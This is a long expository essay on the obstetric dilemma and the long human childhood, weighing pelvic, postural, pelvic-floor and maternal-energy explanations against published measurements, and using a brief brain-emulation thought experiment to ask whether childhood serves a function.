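# The obstetric dilemma and the long human childhood: constraint or function, and what a brain emulation could leave out

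## What has to be explained about human birth and childhood

The obstetric dilemma is a hypothesis about why human babies are born helpless. On this account, upright walking favoured a narrow pelvis while selection for a bigger brain favoured a large head, so babies came to be born earlier, while the head could still fit through. Some anthropologists think the mother's energy supply limits the length of pregnancy instead. Both explanations concern birth, but human development is also unusual afterwards. People take some eighteen years to grow up, longer than any other ape, and others have to feed them for much of that time.

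The question belongs to evolutionary biology, but the answer also has practical consequences. If helplessness and slow growth result only from a physical limit, a human mind free of that limit could skip them. But if people acquire their skills or values by growing up slowly, a mind that skipped this process would lack some of them.

### Altricial, precocial and secondarily altricial

Zoologists call a species altricial if its young start life helpless and undeveloped, and precocial if they can sense and move much as adults do. *Translating time*, a 2025 review of how to compare development across species, gives cats, dogs and owls as examples of altricial species, and ducks, zebras and seals as examples of precocial ones. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* (Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues, 2023) lists more traits that distinguish the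 two groups in mammals. Altricial mammals have large litters after short pregnancies, and their newborns have bare skin and closed eyes and ears. Precocial mammals have few young after a long pregnancy, and their newborns have hair and working senses and can move around soon after birth.

A human newborn fits most of the precocial description. It usually comes alone, after a long pregnancy, with its eyes open. It can hear before birth, and has already learned some features of its mother's language in the womb, as Kliesch (2025) notes in *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*. But it can't move around, or even cling to its mother. Some of that weakness may lie in the body more than in the brain. Newborns make stepping movements when held upright. These disappear at around three months, because the legs have become too heavy, and come back when the legs are in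 water. Gómez-Robles and colleagues also cite a comparison of captive chimpanzees with human babies over the first thirty days of life, in which the two differed clearly on only one of 25 behavioural traits, muscle tone.

The Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann coined the term "secondary altriciality" for this mixed condition. He argued in *Preface to a Science of Man* (1962) that the earliest mammals bore helpless young and that precocial newborns came later. His evidence was that the eyelids of precocial mammals still grow together for a time in the womb, a protection that makes sense only for an animal about to be born too soon. Monkeys and their relatives belong to the precocial group, so human helplessness is "secondary" in the sense that it evolved again within a group that had mostly lost it.

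Portmann also estimated how early human birth is. *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues, 2012) gives the usual version of the estimate, that a human pregnancy would have to last 18 to 21 months to produce a newborn as neurologically and cognitively developed as a newborn chimpanzee. Portmann's own essay gives 20 to 22 months and deliberately sets the great apes aside, comparing humans with monkeys, hoofed animals, seals and whales. The young of these species can perform the adult movements at birth, and their brains at most double in size afterwards. A human child reaches that point at about its first birthday, when it takes up the posture of its species and its brain has only to grow by a factor of 1.5. This is the basis for the claim that "we are born a year sooner".

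The estimate depends heavily on what one measures. In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) collect later estimates that range from almost zero to seven months, and they conclude that Portmann's was too high.

### The brain at birth

The most common measure in this literature is the brain proportion at birth, which is the size of the newborn's brain divided by the size of the adult's. For chimpanzees it is about 40% or slightly less. Although brains can simply be weighed, published figures for humans vary widely, from about 20% to 30%.

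Most of the spread seems to come from the choice of adult brain size. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, a study of cell counts in the human cortex, gives 409 grams for the newborn brain and 1,325 for the adult brain, or 31%. Dunsworth and colleagues give a similar newborn size, 350 to 400 cubic centimetres, since a cubic centimetre of brain weighs about a gram. But they also put 40% of an adult brain at 640 cubic centimetres, which implies an adult brain of 1,600 and a newborn brain only 22% to 25% of that size. The date of weighing matters a little too, because the brain is still growing fast and weighs 366 grams at 36 weeks of pregnancy. Researchers also generally compare an average for newborns from one place with an average for adults from another, as Gómez-Robles and colleagues say of their own data, rather than following the same people from birth to adulthood.

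A newborn's brain can be a low fraction of adult size either because the newborn's brain is small or because the adult's is very large. Human newborns have bigger brains than the newborns of any other ape, so a figure of 25% doesn't by itself show that anything about birth changed.

### From birth to adulthood

"Childhood" here means the period from birth to adulthood, though some anthropologists use the word only for the stage after weaning when a child cannot yet feed itself. The ages in the table are rough. The human ages for weaning and first birth come from societies without modern birth control, and the ages at first birth for humans and chimpanzees are averages.

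| | Humans | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Length of pregnancy | 38–40 weeks | 32 weeks |
| First unaided steps | 10–14 months | 3–5 months |
| First words | about 12 months | none |
| Weaning | 2–3 years | 5 years |
| Brain reaches adult size | 5–7 years, or about 12 by MRI | 2–5 years |
| Puberty | about 13 years | before 13 years |
| First birth | 19.5 years | 13.3 years |
| Myelin of the cortex matures | early adulthood or later | before puberty |

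Chimpanzees do walk earlier than humans, but their lead is easy to exaggerate. Kliesch puts the start of walking in chimpanzees at three to five months, but an infant that can take a few steps is still far from independent. *Restructuring of Femoral Cortical Bone During Growth and Locomotor Development*, a study of chimpanzee thigh bones, reports that in the wild the mother carries her infant for the first two months, and that at about three months it has only begun to support itself by holding on to her fur. The human figure, from *Can slow and (un)steady still win the race?*, a 2026 review of walking in children born preterm, is also imprecise, because researchers disagree about whether walking means taking three, five or ten steps in a row. Kliesch's range for humans is 8 to 12 months.

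Human development is slow overall, but weaning comes early. Kotler and Haig (2018), in *The tempo of human childhood*, the source of the ages for weaning and first birth, point out that a chimpanzee mother nurses until her offspring can feed itself, and only then has another. Human mothers stop much sooner, while the child still has milk teeth that can't cope with adult food. The first permanent molar comes through at about six, and the change to an adult diet is complete at about seven. For several years, then, a weaned child lives on food that others have found and prepared, often while its mother is nursing the next baby.

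The human brain reaches its full size well before its wiring matures. It has about 80% of its adult weight within two or three years of birth. Classic studies put full size at five to seven years, but MRI scans have since moved that to about twelve, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) report in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*. Myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds signals along nerve fibres, takes much longer to finish forming. *Myelination across cortical hierarchies and depths in humans and macaques* describes how it forms early in the regions that handle sensation and movement and late in the association cortex, which combines information from the rest and includes much of the frontal lobe. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, this process continues past adolescence in humans but stops long before puberty in chimpanzees. Cortical maturation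 may have no clear end point. In *Humans have a longer period of cortical maturation*, a 2025 comparison with macaque monkeys, fewer than half of the human cortical regions had levelled off by the age of 36.

Humans usually become parents years after puberty. According to *Evolutionary Perspective in Child Growth*, girls become able to conceive at about 15 on average and boys able to father a child at about 17, and even in pre-industrial societies they usually have their first child about four years later. A female chimpanzee has her first baby at about the age when a human girl enters puberty.

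### Three quantities

Arguments about human helplessness often conflate when birth happens, how immature the newborn is, and how many years growth takes afterwards.

A newborn can be immature because it was born early, or because its brain develops slowly and is less far along after a pregnancy of ordinary length. Across mammals, the time of the first unsupported step depends closely on the size of the adult brain and not on the timing of birth, as *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains. Lambs and elk calves, which have to run almost at once, are able to because they stay in the womb for longer. Their brains mature no faster than expected for their size. By the same reasoning, a human baby might walk late simply because its brain will be very large, whatever the date of its birth.

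The newborn's immaturity is even more clearly separate from the length of childhood. If evolution had moved human birth a year earlier and changed nothing else, the baby would be less developed at birth but would reach every later stage at the same time after conception. Its age at each stage, counted from birth, would be one year higher. Humans first give birth about six years later in life than chimpanzees, so even if Portmann is right about the whole extra year outside the womb, five of those years remain unexplained.

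In *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth*, Cerrito, Burkart and van Schaik (2026) separate the newborn's immaturity from the slow growth of childhood. They regard the immaturity as a lag that children make up quickly, with little bearing on the overall pattern of a human life, and they look for another cause of the slow growth.

The timing of birth, the newborn's stage of development and the length of childhood may each have a separate cause. The pelvis or the mother's energy supply could set the date of birth, while the size of the adult brain determines how developed the baby is by then and something else prolongs childhood. One cause might also account for two of the three. Neither confirming nor refuting the obstetric dilemma would by itself explain the long childhood.

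### Constraint artifact and function

A constraint artifact is a trait that exists only because a physical limit ruled out something better, and serves no purpose once the limit is gone. A function is something useful that a trait does now, whatever caused the trait to evolve. The first term concerns a trait's origin and the second its present use, so a trait can begin as a constraint artifact and acquire a function later.

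The soft spots on a baby's head, for example, are gaps between the bones of the skull. In humans they close at 18 months to two years, according to *Unique Aspects of Human Placentation*. A solid skull would protect the brain better, but it couldn't expand as the brain grew, so the bones stay separate and grow at their edges. Young birds and reptiles have such seams too, although they only have to get out of an egg. Charles Darwin concluded in *On the Origin of Species* that the seams arose from the way skulls grow, and that mammals then benefited from them at birth, when the loose bones let the head change shape in the birth canal. If a skull could grow in one piece, the original reason for the gaps would be gone, but closing them before birth would still be a bad idea.

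Large traits can have the same sort of history. In the evolutionary model that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles discuss, the human brain reaches its present size as a by-product of selection on fertility, but that doesn't make it useless. Gómez-Robles and colleagues allow that some limit may have forced early birth and that the extra months of brain growth outside the womb then proved an advantage. (Portmann thought early birth served learning from the start.) Finding the limit that first produced a trait therefore doesn't settle whether one could now remove the trait without losing something else, because other things may have come to depend on it.

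A brain emulation is a proposed computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's behaviour and, on most accounts, its mind. It would have no birth canal to pass through and no mother whose metabolism must support it, so neither of the limits that biologists usually blame for early birth would apply. An emulation copied from an adult would already carry the results of the original's childhood. The harder case is an emulation that starts from an infant's brain, or one whose makers want to shorten its development or leave parts of it out. Such an emulation would test why human childhood is long. If the long childhood is only a by-product of the limits on birth, the makers could shorten it or omit parts and lose nothing. If it has a function, the emulated child would still need whatever a childhood supplies.

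## The pelvis as a limit on the newborn's head

Anthropologists had linked hard births to upright walking for decades before anyone used the link to explain why human babies are born helpless. In *The Scars of Human Evolution* (1951), Wilton Krogman listed difficult childbirth among the ailments caused by walking on two legs, because the pelvis had changed shape and heads had since grown. In a 1960 magazine article mostly about tools, Sherwood Washburn coined the term "obstetrical dilemma" and suggested that human mothers resolve it by delivering the fetus "at a much earlier stage of development". Haeusler, Grunstra and colleagues (2021) trace this history in *The obstetrical dilemma hypothesis* and point out that Washburn never specified what "earlier" meant.

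### How upright walking changed the birth canal

The pelvis is a ring of bone that a baby has to pass through at birth. The two hip bones meet in front at the pubic symphysis, a cartilage joint, and at the back each joins the sacrum, the fused lower part of the spine. The upper part of each hip bone is a broad blade called the ilium. In apes the ilium is tall, so the sacrum sits well away from the hip joints. As human ancestors began to walk upright, the ilium became shorter. This brought the sacrum closer to the hip joints, which helps balance the trunk over the legs, but it also brought the back wall of the birth canal closer to the front wall.

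Haeusler and colleagues compare the canals of several species after scaling each by the size of the ball at the top of the thigh bone. By this measure the entrance to the human canal is 93% as wide from side to side as a chimpanzee's, but only 61% as deep from front to back. The human canal is also twisted. These are its average dimensions across 24 populations:

| Level of the canal | Side to side | Front to back |
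|---|---|---|
| Inlet (the entrance) | 12.5 cm | 10.7 cm |
| Midplane | 10.0 cm | 12.4 cm |
| Outlet | 12.0 cm | 11.8 cm |

The midplane is narrow because two points of bone, the ischial spines, project into the canal from either side. A baby's head is longer from front to back than it is wide, so the baby usually enters the canal facing the mother's side and then turns about 90 degrees. The shoulders have to turn after the head. Most babies also tuck in the chin, which brings a shorter diameter of the head into line with the canal, and the loose skull bones give a little. The mother's pelvis gives less. Her pubic symphysis widens by about 3 mm in late pregnancy, and the tip of her sacrum can swing back by 2 cm at most. In some monkeys, the ligaments loosen enough to enlarge the whole canal. A chimpanzee's canal is short, almost straight and deeper than it is wide all the way down, so its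 shape doesn't force the baby to turn.

### From a tight fit to a less developed baby

When the baby's head does not fit through the pelvis, labour stops even though the womb keeps contracting. Obstructed labour directly causes an estimated 8% to 17% of maternal deaths, according to Haeusler and colleagues, and about 65% of cases come from a mismatch between head and pelvis. Most of the others happen because the baby is lying the wrong way round. Childbirth is also dangerous without hospitals or modern diets. Among the Aché, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, the mother died in one of every 150 births, though not all of these deaths may have involved a tight fit.

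A smaller baby would pass through the birth canal more easily but would be less likely to survive infancy. Selection should therefore settle on a size at birth where a slightly larger head would cause as many deaths as it prevented. If adult brains get larger over many generations while the canal stays the same, the fetus's head will be bigger at each stage of development, so the best time for birth will come at an earlier stage. Mothers who give birth at that stage will leave more surviving children, and the average newborn will have more of its brain growth still to come. The pregnancy need not get shorter in weeks if the fetus also matures more slowly.

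The pelvis can limit the size of the newborn's head only if something stops the birth canal from growing along with the head. If a larger canal has few disadvantages for the mother, selection can enlarge it without changing the baby's development. A tight fit between the newborn's head and the space inside the mother's pelvis does not by itself show that the fit changed anything else. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, a 2026 study of birth-canal fit, reports that the fit is even tighter in some other primates.

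### How much room a more developed head would need

Dunsworth and colleagues ask how much larger the canal would have to be for a human baby to be born with 40% of its adult brain size, as chimpanzees are. They treat the head of such a baby, with its brain of 640 cubic centimetres, as a sphere. A sphere of volume V has a diameter of

d = (6V/π)^(1/3)

so a newborn brain of 375 cubic centimetres, about today's average, is 8.9 cm across, and one of 640 is 10.7 cm across. With membranes, bone and skin, Dunsworth and colleagues put the larger head at 11 to 12 cm. They put today's head at about 9 cm and conclude that the canal would need up to 3 cm of extra room.

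That is probably too much. Nine centimetres is roughly the diameter of the bare brain, while the figure for the larger head includes its coverings. If the coverings are equally thick on both heads, the difference is 1.7 or 1.8 cm. The target of 640 cubic centimetres is also high, since it implies an adult brain of 1,600. For an adult brain of 1,350, the target is 540, which is a sphere 10.1 cm across, and the head has to grow by only 1.2 cm. Both corrections support Dunsworth and colleagues' argument that the pelvis could have accommodated a more developed baby.

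Unlike a real head, the sphere has no short side to turn towards the narrow part of the canal, and no bones that can overlap under pressure. It also omits the shoulders, which can get stuck too, as Dunsworth and colleagues acknowledge. And a single diameter doesn't show where the extra room has to come from. Even without the skull and skin, a brain 10.7 cm across would fill the average inlet from front to back and be too wide for the average midplane. A real head can pass through a tighter space than a sphere of the same volume, but the extra room would still have to come mostly from the canal's short diameters.

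Dunsworth and colleagues also argue that an extra 3 cm lies within the range of women's pelves today. But the average woman couldn't necessarily have that much room easily just because some women do. Among the 13 women whom Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015) scanned for *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*, the distance between the ischial spines had a standard deviation of 0.8 cm. An increase of 1.7 cm is about two standard deviations, so the average woman would need as much room there as only about 2% of women have now. Selection can move an average that far over a hundred thousand years if nothing opposes it.

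### What wider hips cost in walking

Most later versions of the hypothesis name the energy cost of walking as the opposing force. At every step the body stands briefly on one leg. Its weight lies to the inner side of the hip joint, so the pelvis would drop on the unsupported side if muscles on the outside of the hip, the hip abductors, did not hold it level. The pelvis stays level when two turning forces balance:

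muscle force × r = external force × R

Here r is the lever arm of the muscles, the distance from the hip joint to the line along which they pull. R is the lever arm of the external force, which comes up from the ground through the leg. The traditional model assumes this force runs straight up through the middle of the body, which would make R half the distance between the hip joints. In the women Warrener and colleagues scanned, half that distance was 8.8 cm on average and r was 5.2 cm, so the muscles would have to pull with 1.7 times the external force. If the joints were 3 cm further apart, R would be 10.3 cm and the muscles would have to pull 17% harder.

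But the ground pushes a walking person's foot sideways as well as up, and the moving leg has its own weight and momentum. Dunsworth and colleagues report Warrener's measurements of 15 men and women, which combined MRI scans with recordings of their walking. Half the hip width accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in the lever arm R. Warrener and colleagues then scanned 26 people and got usable walking data from 25. Hip width accounted for about 5% of the variation in R, still not statistically distinguishable from zero. The women's measured R averaged 5.5 cm, far below the 8.8 cm that the traditional model assumes.

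They also measured how much oxygen people used on a treadmill. Hip width explained 1.7% of the variation in energy used for walking and 0.3% for running, and neither effect was statistically significant. When walking, women and men used almost the same energy per kilogram per metre, 2.19 joules and 2.14 joules respectively. The women's hip abductors used about a third more energy than the men's, mainly because the women had a shorter r, but this hardly affected the total because these muscles account for only about 6% of the energy used in walking.

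If an extra 3 cm between the hips made the abductors work 17% harder, walking would use about 1% more energy. Energy use varied by some 14% among the participants, so a sample of 25 had almost no chance of revealing a 1% effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large increase in energy use, but not against a small one. The participants were also all fit recreational runners aged 20 to 35, walking indoors on level surfaces with nothing to carry. Women in hunter-gatherer societies regularly walk 5 km or more a day, often with heavy loads.

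The same scans show that the canal can widen without moving the hip joints much. The women's ischial spines were 1.7 cm further apart than the men's, but their hip joints were only 0.4 cm further apart, a difference that wasn't significant. The balls of the women's thigh bones are smaller, so the centres of their hip joints lie closer to the edge of the canal.

Defenders of the dilemma have reanalysed the data. Haeusler and colleagues divided the sample by sex and found that women with wider hips used more energy in walking and running, but men with wider hips did not, though they admit that the sample is too small to fit a reliable line. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (Grunstra, Betti and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed computer simulations of 23 women from *Hip width and metabolic energy expenditure of abductor muscles* (Kramer and Sylvester, 2023), which had found no detectable effect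 of hip width on the energy that the abductors use. The reanalysis did find an effect, which fell to about a third of its size after correction for body mass, height and speed but stayed statistically significant. This second reanalysis is the more interesting one, because dividing a small sample after the first analysis has found nothing can easily produce spurious patterns.

Grunstra and colleagues add that people have walked upright for at least four million years. Selection has probably removed the pelves that were very bad for walking, and those that remain may be too similar to show a disadvantage. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to test on living people, because it would fit the results whether or not a study found a disadvantage.

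Simulations can test pelves that no real person has. Gildee and Kramer (2026), in *Testing the limits*, used recordings of ten adults walking to simulate bodies with the hip joints 20% and 40% further apart or closer together. Even the smaller change is about 3.5 cm, more than Dunsworth and colleagues' larger head would require. With wider hips, the abductors worked harder but some other muscles worked less, and total energy use stayed within the normal differences between people. That is a lenient standard, because a small average increase in energy use can matter to selection even when individual differences hide it. Stansfield, Egner and colleagues (2026), in *Did energy costs of walking limit the evolution of a larger human birth canal?*, let their simulated walkers adapt. Gildee and Kramer report that a 20% change in width altered these walkers' total energy use by about 1%, which agrees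 well with the rough calculation from the 6% share.

The abductors' own energy use did rise in proportion to hip width in these simulations. Stansfield, Egner and colleagues therefore suggest that the limit, if there is one, lies in particular muscles that tire over long distances. This is possible, but it is a new hypothesis. Evidence that whole-body energy use limits the width of the pelvis would have supported the old one better.

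### Depth instead of width

Haeusler and colleagues object more fundamentally that these tests concern the wrong dimension. Washburn's article was about the shortening of the hip bone, which made the birth canal shallower from front to back. Width was emphasised later, especially in a 1992 review by Karen Rosenberg, partly because anatomists had reconstructed a very wide pelvis for *Australopithecus*, an early upright ancestor or near relative of humans. The comparison with chimpanzees supports Washburn's version, since the human inlet has lost far more depth than width. Its depth also varies less between populations than its width (a standard deviation of 0.44 cm against 0.73 cm), as one would expect if selection constrained depth more tightly.

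*The evolution of pelvic canal shape and rotational birth in humans* (Stansfield, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) links the disadvantage of a deeper pelvis to upright posture. An upright trunk has to balance above the hip joints. In a deeper pelvis the sacrum would lie further back, and the weight of the trunk would fall behind the joints. A person could correct this by tipping the sacrum forward and arching the lower back more. But a strong arch puts shearing strain on the vertebrae and the discs between them, and doctors associate it with chronic back pain, slipped vertebrae and herniated discs. Pregnancy already increases the arch, because the mother has to balance the weight in front. A chimpanzee can have a deep pelvis because it spends most of its time on all fours.

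If this is right, it answers Warrener and colleagues' question of why women's hips have not become even wider if extra width has so little disadvantage. The inlet is already almost 2 cm wider than it is deep, so more width would add space where the head doesn't need it.

The evidence for a limit on depth is indirect, however, and consists mostly of correlations between the shape of the pelvis and the curve of the spine, along with what doctors know about back problems. Haeusler and colleagues say that studies of how depth affects movement are "particularly lacking". So the experiments on walking have greatly weakened the width version of the dilemma but barely affected Washburn's own. Depth also can't be the only limit, because further down, at the ischial spines, the canal is narrowest from side to side.

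### Other reasons for a small canal

Women have larger birth canals than men, although their bodies are smaller on average. Men and women share most of the genes that build the pelvis, so selection for larger canals in women should have enlarged men's canals too, unless something opposed it in men. Haeusler and colleagues take the difference as evidence of such opposing selection. Dunsworth has suggested instead that hormones and the size of the female organs widen a woman's pelvis as it grows. As Grunstra and colleagues reply, the two explanations are compatible because genes also influence how strongly bone responds to hormones. The difference shows that birth has helped to shape the pelvis, but not what disadvantage larger canals carry.

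The best-developed alternative to walking as an explanation for the narrow birth canal involves the pelvic floor, a sheet of muscle and connective tissue that closes the bottom of the canal. In an upright animal, it has to help hold up the abdominal organs and, in pregnancy, the fetus. A larger sheet sags more under the same pressure, as a larger trampoline does. If the pelvic floor fails, it can cause incontinence or prolapse, in which an organ such as the womb slips down into or out of the vagina. Up to 45% of women have some form of these disorders at some point in their lives.

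Stansfield, Fischer and colleagues used this idea to explain the twist in the canal. They simulated pelvic floors of the same area and thickness but different shapes, and pressed on each with a force typical of straining. In their most realistic model, the floor sagged most when its depth from front to back was 0.83 of its width, and much less as it became deeper. The real lower canal is 1.10 to 1.28 times as deep as it is wide, depending on the population. On this account, the ischial spines stick out because they support the floor, and the baby has to turn because the inlet and the lower canal are under different pressures. Size still matters more than shape, since an increase of one standard deviation in the floor's size adds about 2.8 times as much sag as an equivalent change in shape.

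A model of a membrane can't show how many women with roomy birth canals develop a pelvic-floor disorder. Haeusler and colleagues count three clinical studies that found more of these disorders in women with wider pelves and two that found no connection. Fischer and Stansfield (2026), in *Human evolution and the obstetrical dilemma*, review comparative, clinical and modelling evidence and judge the association to be strong. Grunstra and colleagues, who also favour the hypothesis, call pelvic dimensions only a minor risk factor. The disorders become more common with age and with each birth, and a prolapse after a woman's last child affects selection much less than one that prevents a second. However, some young women who have never given birth also have pelvic-floor disorders.

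Bats offer some support for the idea that the pelvic floor limits pelvis size. Female bats bear young weighing 10% to 45% as much as the mother, and have a gap at the front of the pelvis that lets them through. In males the bones are typically fused. Grunstra, Zachos and colleagues (2019), in *Humans as inverted bats*, suggest that bats can have this gap because they mostly roost upside down, which takes the weight off the pelvic floor. Others have proposed that a firm pelvic floor matters for erections, so selection on men keeps the pelvis small, but nobody had tested this when Haeusler and colleagues wrote their review.

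Climate probably matters less for birth. A narrow trunk sheds heat better, and people in hot places tend to have narrower pelves. But pelvic width is usually measured across the tops of the hip bones, which lie above the birth canal and can be closer together without making the canal narrow.

### What the genetics of the pelvis adds

Genetic studies can look for these costs in far larger samples than any walking experiment can. In *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (2025), Xu and colleagues used a neural network to measure the pelvis in 31,115 X-ray scans from UK Biobank, a British health database. They found 180 regions of the genome associated with seven pelvic measurements. They also tested whether the variants associated with a large or small birth canal are associated with other traits.

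Larger canals were associated with a slower walking pace and a higher risk of hip arthritis, and narrower ones with fewer pelvic-floor disorders but more obstructed labour. A compromise between several competing pressures would produce this pattern, which gives some support to both the walking and the pelvic-floor explanations. Larger canals were also associated with less back pain, which is harder to fit into a simple account.

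Walking pace does not measure the energy that walking takes, though, and people with arthritic hips may walk slowly just because of the arthritis. The scans are flat images taken from the front, so they show width and height much better than depth, and Washburn's version of the hypothesis remains largely untested. The associations also come from people now living in Britain, where obstructed labour seldom ends in death.

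Xu and colleagues found that people with genes for a wide head also tend to have genes for a wide birth canal. This reduces the dilemma a little, because a woman likely to have a large-headed baby is also somewhat more likely to have room for it. Earlier work on bones had found that women with larger heads tend to have rounder pelvic inlets, a shape that many obstetricians consider favourable, though its advantage is in doubt. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, a 2026 study of fossil pelves, reports that women's inlets differ from men's in size but not in shape, and that the classic data do not reliably link shape to complications.

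### Why some births still fail

Natural selection ought to be good at eliminating births that kill both mother and child. *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (Mitteroecker et al., 2016) offers an explanation for why it hasn't. The model assumes that reproductive success rises slowly as the fit gets tighter, because bigger newborns survive better and smaller canals have advantages of their own. Once the head is too big for the canal, success drops to almost nothing. Success is therefore highest at the edge of this cliff, where the head only just fits. But births vary, so a population whose average is close to the edge will have some births in which the head is too big.

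An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose "spare room", the size of the canal minus the size of the head, varies between births in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mm. A birth with just enough room scores 100 for reproductive success, each extra 5 mm lowers the score by 5 points, and a birth with too little room scores zero.

| Average spare room | Births that fail | Average score |
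|---|---|---|
| 15 mm | 0.1% | 85 |
| 10 mm | 2.3% | 88 |
| 5 mm | 15.9% | 79 |

The population does best with an average of about 10.2 mm, where 2% of births fail. Moving to 15 mm would save nearly all of these, but every other birth would lose a few points, and the total would be lower. Selection can't simply remove the families at risk, because each child inherits a new mixture of the genes for head size and pelvis size. (A caesarean section removes the cliff.)

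Grunstra and colleagues defend the model but note that it rests on theory rather than direct observation. The slow rise in success is the hardest part to measure, and the result depends heavily on it. If 5 mm of spare room lowers success by 1 point instead of 5, then 0.3% of births fail at the best average. If it lowers success by 10 points, 4.5% fail. The model can therefore match almost any rate of obstructed labour that doctors might report, so a match is weak evidence that the model is true. The model does show that a steady rate of failure is compatible with selection, even when the advantage of a tight fit is small.

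Today's rate may also differ from the one that evolution produced, because diet can change the fit within a generation. Poor food in childhood can leave a woman with a small pelvis, and plentiful food in pregnancy can give her a large baby. In one comparison that Warrener and colleagues cite, the head failed to fit in 6% of births when the baby was unusually large for its stage of pregnancy, and in 2.1% when it weighed under 4 kg. Haeusler and colleagues describe work in which the best predictor of a country's caesarean rate was how much taller its people had recently become. Where height has recently risen, babies grow under better conditions than their mothers did. Some of the failures that the model is meant to explain may therefore be recent.

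Even if the model is right, it works equally well whether the advantage of a small canal comes from walking, posture or the pelvic floor. It also compares only the size of the head with the size of the canal, so it would predict the same failures in a species whose young could walk within an hour of birth, as long as their heads fitted just as tightly. Grunstra and colleagues themselves maintain that the conflict over the size of the pelvis is real, but they no longer defend the idea that evolution solved it by shortening pregnancy.

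## The mother's energy supply as a limit on pregnancy

Human pregnancy ends with much of the brain's growth still to come. If the pelvis is not the reason, the main alternative explanation is the mother's energy supply. A fetus needs more energy as it grows, and a woman can eat, digest and pass on only so much. *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties* (2022) traces the idea to Martin, a biologist who studied brain size across mammals. The anthropologist Peter Ellison used it to explain how labour starts.

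### The metabolic crossover

Ellison's "metabolic crossover" hypothesis of 2001 proposes what starts labor in an individual pregnancy. Late in pregnancy, the fetus has to feed a fast-growing brain and store the fat it will need after birth. Ellison thought that the placenta, which passes nutrients from the mother's blood to the fetus, could not deliver fatty acids fast enough to meet these needs, so the fetus begins to starve. Starvation makes it release more cortisol, a stress hormone that sets off the changes that make the womb contract.

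The EGG hypothesis ("energetics of gestation and growth"), which Dunsworth, Ellison and colleagues proposed in 2012, also holds that the fetus's energy demand overtakes the mother's supply, but it attributes the limit to her whole metabolism. The energy a fetus needs rises roughly exponentially, because it has ever more tissue to maintain and build. But the mother's energy use reaches twice her resting rate by about the sixth month and then levels off. By nine months the fetus's needs bring her close to the most she can sustain, and even one more month would probably be too much. After birth the baby grows more slowly than in the womb, so her total stays within the limit. A baby born as developed as a newborn chimpanzee would be like a seven-month-old human infant, and carrying it that long would take far more energy than the mother could sustain.

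On this account, human babies are born helpless because the adult brain is so large that most of its growth remains after nine months, which is about as long as the mother can meet the energy demands of pregnancy. The account does not require human pregnancy to be short compared with that of other apes.

Dunsworth listed the evidence for a crossover in Scientific American's *How to Apply an Evolutionary Hypothesis about Gestation to Your Pregnancy*. Women with little body fat have shorter pregnancies, and women at high altitude can give birth earlier. When pregnant women in the Gambia got extra food, their babies were bigger and fewer were born preterm. Pregnancies can also last longer when the fetus has an abnormal brain. These findings fit the hypothesis, but thin air limits oxygen as well as energy, and an abnormal fetal brain might fail to send a hormonal signal. The Gambian result is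 the most direct evidence, but it shows only that hunger can bring birth forward, and most full-term pregnancies may not involve hunger.

### How hard a pregnant body works

Metabolic scope is daily energy use divided by basal metabolic rate, the energy used at complete rest. It lets researchers compare people of different sizes. In pregnancy they also count the energy that goes into new tissue, and they divide by the woman's basal rate before she was pregnant:

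metabolic scope = (daily energy use + energy stored as fat and protein) / basal rate before pregnancy

The figures for the EGG hypothesis come mainly from a 1993 study by Goldberg and colleagues, who followed 12 British women from before conception. In week 36 the women used 2,689 kcal a day and stored another 181 as fat and 33 as protein, for a total of 2,903. Dividing that total by their basal rate before pregnancy, 1,446 kcal a day, gives a metabolic scope of 2.01. Their scope was 1.57 before pregnancy, 1.96 in week 24 and 2.00 in week 30.

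This levelling off is the evidence for a ceiling, but energy use might level off for other reasons. By week 36 the women's basal rate had risen to 1,804 kcal, because they had more living tissue to maintain. Everything they did above complete rest took only about 7% more energy than before pregnancy, although they weighed 19% more, so they were probably moving around less. A woman may move less because she is short of energy, or because she is heavy and her back hurts, and we can't tell which from the 12 women's figures.

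### Twelve studies instead of one

Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, gathered every study they could find that measured total energy use in pregnancy. They excluded three for problems of method, which left 12 studies with 303 women from eight countries. These are some of the highest values that the groups reached:

| Women | Number measured | Week of pregnancy | Metabolic scope |
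|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 19 | 36 | 2.39 |
| Gambia | 6 | 20 | 2.33 |
| United States | 10 | 36 | 2.24 |
| United States | 63 | 36 | 2.19 |
| Colombia | 43 | 35 | 2.09 |
| Britain (Goldberg) | 12 | 36 | 2.01 |
| Netherlands | 12 | 34 | 1.86 |

In four of the 12 studies, scope exceeded 2.1, the supposed ceiling. The Gambian study is weak evidence because it compares six pregnant women with different women who were not pregnant. The larger American study is much better evidence because its thin, average and heavy groups each exceeded 2.1. The average scope across all 12 studies rose until the last measurement. Only two studies besides Goldberg's show any levelling off, and in one of those, scope had already peaked in the first months.

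If women gave birth when their energy use reached a fixed ceiling, those who used the most energy should deliver early and those who used the least should deliver late. Cordey and colleagues found no sign of this. The Dutch women were far below 2.1 in week 34, yet only one of the 12 went well past her due date. A group of American women with similarly low energy use gave birth at 39.1 weeks on average. The evidence about early births is weaker than it looks, because although Cordey and colleagues stress that the studies with the highest values reported no early births, at least one American study in the set had excluded five women who delivered preterm.

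Dunsworth had already answered this kind of test in the Scientific American essay, arguing that the EGG hypothesis is about species. She compared using it to explain why one woman went nine days over her due date to using the rules of mammalian body size to explain why one elephant is 9 cm taller than another. This is a fair defence of the EGG hypothesis, but it does not defend the crossover. Dunsworth and colleagues joined the two in 2012, when they wrote that metabolic stress determines the timing of labour. If metabolic stress does not trigger labour, selection must have fixed a length of pregnancy that keeps most mothers below the ceiling, and the whole argument depends on how high the ceiling is.

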